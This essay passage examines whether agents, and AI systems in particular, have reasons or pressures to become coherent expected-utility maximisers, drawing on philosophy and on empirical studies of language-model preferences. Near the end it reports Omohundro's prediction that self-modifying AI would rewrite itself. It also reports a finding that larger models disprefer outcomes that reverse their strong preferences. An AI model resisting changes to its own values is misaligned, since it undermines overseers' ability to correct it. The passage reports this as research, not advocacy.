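J. David Velleman gives a different explanation in his 1993 essay "The Story of Rational Action". He thinks the axioms matter to agents because agents want to make sense to themselves.

This is part of a larger theory in *The Possibility of Practical Reason* (2014), where Velleman argues that action has a constitutive aim, an aim that sets the standard of success for action as such. People act with different goals, but anything that counts as an action must have this aim as well. Similarly, a person can guess or pretend for many purposes, but an attitude that didn't aim at the truth at all wouldn't be a belief.

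Velleman thinks the aim of action is a kind of self-knowledge. In his *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, he explains that agents want to know what they are doing now, and that they manage this mainly by knowing what they are about to do. Somebody who walks into the kitchen and forgets why they came will usually stop until they remember. They could keep moving around, but they wouldn't know what they were doing.

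If Velleman is right, a representation theorem is useful to an agent that is trying to understand itself. If the agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, it can explain each choice by how much it wanted the possible outcomes and how likely it thought them. Being describable as an expected utility maximiser is not in itself a reason to satisfy the axioms. But this agent has a reason to satisfy them, even if it doesn't want coherence for its own sake, because coherence helps it understand what it is doing.

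Velleman's account therefore resembles the view that incoherence frustrates ends the agent already has, except that every agent shares the end in question. If the unmoved diner's tastes make less sense to them than coherent tastes would, the diner has a reason to change those tastes, whether or not they care about proofs.

Kim's remark about the three cities suggests that they do make less sense. The diner can't explain their swaps by how much they like each topping, because no set of amounts would fit them. But they could say that their tastes work like rock, paper, scissors, where each topping beats one of the others and loses to the third. This explanation is short and accurate, and it lets them predict what they will do next. It leaves out what makes mushroom better than onion to them, which a curious diner may find unsatisfying.

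Frieda has less trouble explaining her choices. Buchak's risk-weighted theory describes her using utilities, credences and an attitude to risk. The standard theory lacks the last of these, but "I hate to throw away a sure thing" is as easy to understand as most explanations people give. If she made herself satisfy independence while still feeling that way, her choices might make less sense to her than they do now.

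The owner of the egg kept it because it is beautiful, though she can't explain why she chose it over the album. *Beyond Rationalism* discusses an argument, which Joseph Raz opposes, that people couldn't understand their own actions if they sometimes had to choose between options that can't be compared, because they could say only that they saw no reason to prefer either option and took one. The owner can say more than that, and many people who couldn't explain why they chose one career over another still know what they are doing when they go to work.

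Satisfying completeness wouldn't necessarily help her, either. If she regarded the egg and the album as exactly equal, she would have a complete ranking of the two but still couldn't explain why she took the egg, because an explanation would require a strict preference.

So the wish to make sense gives some support to transitivity but little to independence or completeness. It can also work against coherence. If the diner is known for peculiar tastes in pizza and sees themselves that way, they may understand themselves better by keeping their circular preferences than by adopting a ranking picked at random.

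### Shmagents

The philosopher David Enoch challenges all theories that derive norms from the nature of agency. In *Agency, shmagency* (2006), he imagines a "shmagent", a creature very like an agent but without the aim that agents are supposed to have. When someone tells the shmagent that it can't perform actions without this aim, it answers that it is "perfectly happy performing shmactions", which are just like actions except that they lack the aim.

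Enoch directs that speech at Korsgaard, who thinks that agents aim to constitute themselves, but it would also apply to Velleman. If agents must try to make sense to themselves, a shmagent could reply that it doesn't care about making sense or about whether we call it an agent. The rules of chess apply only to people who have a reason to play, and the rules don't supply that reason. Enoch argues that we would likewise still need a reason to be agents, whatever follows from being one.

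Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. Anyone who plays chess, or any other game, is already an agent. A chess player can also stop playing and ask whether chess is worthwhile, but a person who asks whether agency is worthwhile is still exercising it, because considering reasons is part of what agents do. Even people who think about ending their lives are using their agency to decide whether to give it up. So a shmagent who argues with a philosopher is an agent, and a creature indifferent to agency wouldn't ask for a reason.

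Ferrero adds that if Enoch's challenge worked, it could be repeated without end. Even if we found some wider activity in which agents and shmagents could settle who was right, someone could imagine a creature that was indifferent to that activity too. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* denies that we need a reason to be agents. The nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if there were no further reason to be an agent, just as parents have reasons to look after their children whether or not they had a good reason to become parents.

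These replies are fairly convincing about agency in general, but they give little support to the axioms. Ferrero defines agency broadly, so that agents can guide their conduct by reasons and can ask for reasons and give them. The diner does all of this. They came to class, listened to the arguments and asked what was wrong with their tastes. They can't escape being an agent, but they are already one even with circular preferences. Ferrero deliberately leaves aside whether any particular norms follow from agency, and mentions the worry that agency's basic features may be too thin to yield them.

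Velleman's aim is richer than this and might yield more. But the richer the aim, the easier it is to imagine someone who responds to reasons without having it. If the aim only requires people to know what they are doing, the diner meets it when they reach for the onion slice. If it requires them to explain their tastes by fixed strengths of desire, the diner can ask why that should be part of being an agent, without claiming to stand outside agency. They could even accept Velleman's aim in full and weigh it against their other concerns. They want to make sense to themselves, and in most of their life they do, but making more sense about pizza would mean giving up a preference, and they may not think that worthwhile.

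## Do agents become coherent whether or not they have a reason to?

Suppose a bout of food poisoning puts the pizza diner off mushroom for good. They used to prefer mushroom to onion, and now they prefer onion to mushroom. Their other two preferences haven't changed, so their tastes are finally consistent:

onion ≻ pineapple ≻ mushroom.

The illness made the diner coherent without giving them any reason to be. Someone who only wanted to predict the diner's orders wouldn't care whether the diner had a reason, and much of the writing about coherence in AI is meant to predict behaviour.

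### Two ways to lose a weakness

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, predicted that AI systems would try to act approximately like rational economic agents. He gave his reasons in a talk that year, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). An agent that doesn't maximise expected utility can lose resources and get nothing it values in return. Competitors profit from finding such weaknesses, so markets push agents towards rationality, and natural selection does the same to species. But these pressures remove only weaknesses that others are already exploiting. An AI that could rewrite its own software would look for every weakness it might have, and would remove them all if that didn't take too many resources.

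This argument combines self-reform by the agent with outside pressure, and only self-reform needs a reason the agent can recognise. If a trading program keeps losing money, its owners can replace it with a better one to protect their own finances, and neither program has to understand why.

The difficulties in the diner's case also arise for self-reform. Omohundro counts an agent as exploited only if it gains nothing by its own values, and an agent with circular preferences might think it gained from every trade. *AI prediction case study 5* also objects that the expected utility theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become a maximiser.

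An agent can also become coherent while pursuing something else. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky describes Robert, a hospital administrator with $100 million who wants only to save as many lives as possible. Robert can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people. If he could buy ten such machines instead of the transplant, moving the money would save 30 people instead of one. Once he has made every improvement of this kind, an observer can describe him as putting a consistent price on a life, leaving aside options too big for what remains of his budget. Robert made each change because it would save more people, and he may even think it is wrong to put a price on a life.

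Yudkowsky says that if people can't see a powerful AI defeating its own purposes, they should by default expect it to look to them roughly like an expected utility maximiser. It might still go in circles too hard for it to avoid and too complicated for people to notice. Thornley would object that an agent with gaps in its preferences can also avoid visible losses.

### Grace's pressure

In March 2021 Katja Grace argued for AI Impacts that coherence arguments imply that AI systems face pressure to become more goal-directed, which roughly means consistently making certain outcomes more likely. She was answering Rohin Shah, who had pointed out that even a twitching robot maximises some utility function. Grace replied that behaviour can fit some utility function and still conflict with the preferences that produce it.

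Her example is a program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership with classes they can't attend. A utility function could rank this result first. But if the program just wants its user to have a good membership and more money, it has wasted a dollar a week by its own standards, and it has a reason to change how it weighs the two.

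Grace expects such repairs to be modest. A creature that would trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting to ride a dolphin. It will then waste less and pursue its original goals more effectively. She doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and notes that people still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years. In a footnote, she doubts that a truly incoherent creature must want to reform by its own standards. She assumes for the sake of argument that it does, so she leaves open whether the creature has a reason it can recognise.

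According to another AI Impacts page, a possible loss will change an agent without outside help only if the agent is moved by the loss, can detect the inconsistency, faces a risk large enough to be a priority, and can alter its own preferences. The pizza diner's risk may be too small to prompt a change, even if the other conditions hold. Developers could correct an AI's preferences instead, but they would mainly want the AI to share their own preferences, and it is less clear that coherence would be a further motive.

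Shah replied that the theorems don't show that an intelligent system must care about anything in the first place, though he had never denied that an agent with goals might come under pressure to pursue them more consistently. He and Grace mostly agreed that there may be a pressure that turns weak goals into strong ones, and that it probably doesn't affect a system with no goals. Neither knew how strong this pressure was.

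Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised the different objection that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to be a coherent maximiser. He compared expected utility to health points in games, where characters die when their points run out. Somebody could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always good, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage. But the concept doesn't apply to cells and tissues, so it wouldn't help an engineer design an artificial liver. Another commenter replied that a rigorous theory of health points would be a great help in deciding which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed that it might help with that, but not with designing livers.

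His objection is a serious problem for self-reform. Grace needs the gym program to have real preferences distinct from its behaviour, and she admits that it isn't clear what would count as such a preference. Outside pressure doesn't depend on the program having them. If the program wastes a dollar a week, its user can switch to another one without any theory of the first one's preferences.

### Will advanced AI avoid exploitation?

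The philosopher Adam Bales has examined a more precise version of the prediction. Its two main premises are that others can exploit any agent that violates the axioms and that advanced AI will not be exploitable. Bales rejects both. For example, nobody has an exploitation argument for the continuity axiom. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid even the tiniest chance of disaster, which is odd but isn't a guaranteed loss.

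The usual support for the second premise is that developers, competition and AI itself will all work to make AI more capable, and being exploitable makes an agent less capable. Bales points out that companies are under similar pressure, yet many boards decide by majority vote. Suppose a board has three members with these rankings:

Alice: Z ≻ X ≻ Y

Bob: X ≻ Y ≻ Z

Carol: Y ≻ Z ≻ X

When a company decides by majority vote, each voter can have consistent preferences while majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Successful companies keep voting this way, so these cycles probably do them little harm, or voting has advantages that make up for the harm.

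An AI might gain equally little from being coherent. An incoherent AI loses something only if somebody knows its preferences and is willing and able to exploit them. That person could also take advantage of it by lying or by knowing more about the stock market, and coherent preferences would not protect it from either. The effort spent on making the AI coherent could instead go into teaching it about finance. Exact expected utility calculations are also too demanding for any agent that describes the world in much detail.

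The last drawback Bales describes is one that the AI itself could recognise. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and it designs a successor with consistent preferences by reversing the last of these. The successor will be willing to pay to get A instead of C. The original AI prefers C, so it would see the successor as paying for a worse outcome. The original AI can't meet both conditions of the 2026 theorem about choosing a successor, but that doesn't make this successor any more attractive to it.

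Bales concludes that AI will probably face some pressure to approximate expected utility maximisation, mostly in situations that it is likely to meet and where others might exploit it. This seems right, and it is a much weaker claim than Omohundro's prediction that an AI will try to remove every irrationality. A smaller change might also be enough. A commenter on Grace's essay suggested that a creature might protect itself against one particular money pump without changing its preferences. The diner could do this by never paying for a slice they had just given up.

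### Five hundred outcomes

Researchers can test some of this on language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes by answering "A" or "B". The outcomes came from a list of 500, which included a 10% fall in global poverty and receiving a kayak. In most experiments the researchers asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options. They then estimated a utility for each outcome, with some random variation around it, and checked how well the estimates predicted choices they hadn't used to make them.

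The predictions were more accurate for larger models. The largest models had circular preferences over fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes. Models that scored higher on a standard exam also valued lotteries closer to the probability-weighted average of the prizes' values. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

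These results are good evidence that larger models come closer to satisfying transitivity and the expected utility rule, at least on average. They are weaker evidence about completeness, because a forced choice between "A" and "B" can't reveal a gap in a model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, always answered "A" when the options were a car and $3,000, whichever was listed first. It reliably chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They interpret the constant "A" as expressing indifference, but an agent with a gap, like the owner of the Fabergé egg, might answer the same way. Adding one dollar to the $3,000 would be a better test, since adding $7,000 could close a gap as well as break a tie.

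### What averages can hide

Mazeika and colleagues average a model's answers over both orders of the options, so that a model that always answers "A" counts as indifferent. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) found that averaging can make choices look more orderly than they are. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using six levels of severity and both orders, for a total of 60 sets of choices. In 36 sets, a single ranking agreed with at least half of the model's choices for every pair, but in only eight did it agree with at least 90%. Reversing the order of the options changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one, the violation Grok had ranked worst of seven fell to sixth.

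When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers, four of the five models had a neat ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. The researchers measured the models' first responses, before any reasoning, so models that reason first might do better.

Averaging a model's answers is a reasonable way to find out what it tends to choose. But anyone who deals with the model gets one answer to one version of a question. If the order of the options affects the answer, a trader who controls the order might be able to exploit a model whose average choices are transitive.

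*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) suggests that a model may be more like Bales's company board. In one test, a model had to decide whom a runaway car should kill. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete. Across seven models and four kinds of question, random variation around a single ranking could rarely explain the inconsistencies. A mixture of several consistent rankings, each of which the model follows some of the time, often predicted its choices better.

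The number of rankings varied a lot. In the car dilemmas, one ranking was enough to account for the answers of Google's Gemma 4 31B, but DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers required about five. OLMo 3 7B's answers about which of two American cities has more people also required about five. There is only one correct ranking of cities by population, so a model's extra rankings don't have to represent different values. If they do represent different values, it is harder to imagine how the model would reform itself, because each ranking is already consistent, as Alice's, Bob's and Carol's were.

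Results also depend on what the choices are about. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments and found almost no violations of transitivity. But moving an investment in the list, or adding a third that was plainly worse, could change how strongly a model preferred one to another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested models' estimates of what a person would pay for various items. Someone who would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another should pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. The researchers concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' estimates. These were judgements about somebody else's preferences, though, so they are weak evidence of the models' own. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning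 For Economics* (2026) recommends using such tests to diagnose a particular trained system, and not as evidence that it has a stable utility function.

Buchanan and Foster also showed how outside pressure can shape a model's choices. They trained an openly available model to have each of several attitudes to risk, and its choices then closely matched the targets. The model didn't need a reason of its own to adopt these attitudes, though the researchers had a reason to choose them.

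### Do models work for what they prefer?

To reform itself in the way Omohundro describes, a model would have to be motivated by the prospect of losing something it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested something close to this. They estimated utilities for seven models using the method of Mazeika and colleagues, and the estimates predicted 94.4% of the choices they had set aside. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations for a competition. If a model's work won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

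Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, about what chance would produce. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't improve the models' writing. They could do better, since work written after an instruction to try hard won 76.8% of its comparisons.

If the prospect of gaining a preferred outcome doesn't make a model write a better essay, then the prospect of losing one may not make it revise its preferences. The experiment measured only writing quality, though, and didn't include the most advanced models. Mazeika and colleagues did find that models often name their highest-ranked option when asked an open question, but naming an option takes no extra effort, and revising one's preferences might take a lot.

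Consistent choices have other possible explanations. A model might learn an orderly ranking from the text it was trained on, or developers might reward it for giving consistent answers. Neither would require the model to treat consistency as a reason for anything. To find out whether it does, a researcher could show a model that its choices form a cycle and see whether it changes one of them. A change would still be hard to interpret, because a model that has learned to accept corrections might change its choice after any objection, good or bad.

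A model with coherence as a goal should also be willing to give up other things for it, as the diner would if they valued consistency more than one of their preferences about toppings. *Utility Engineering* reports that larger models had a stronger tendency to rank an outcome low if it involved reversing one of their strong preferences. This is a preference for keeping the preferences they have, and it doesn't show that they have coherence as a goal. A model with circular preferences could also want to keep the preferences it has, which would give it a reason to leave them circular.
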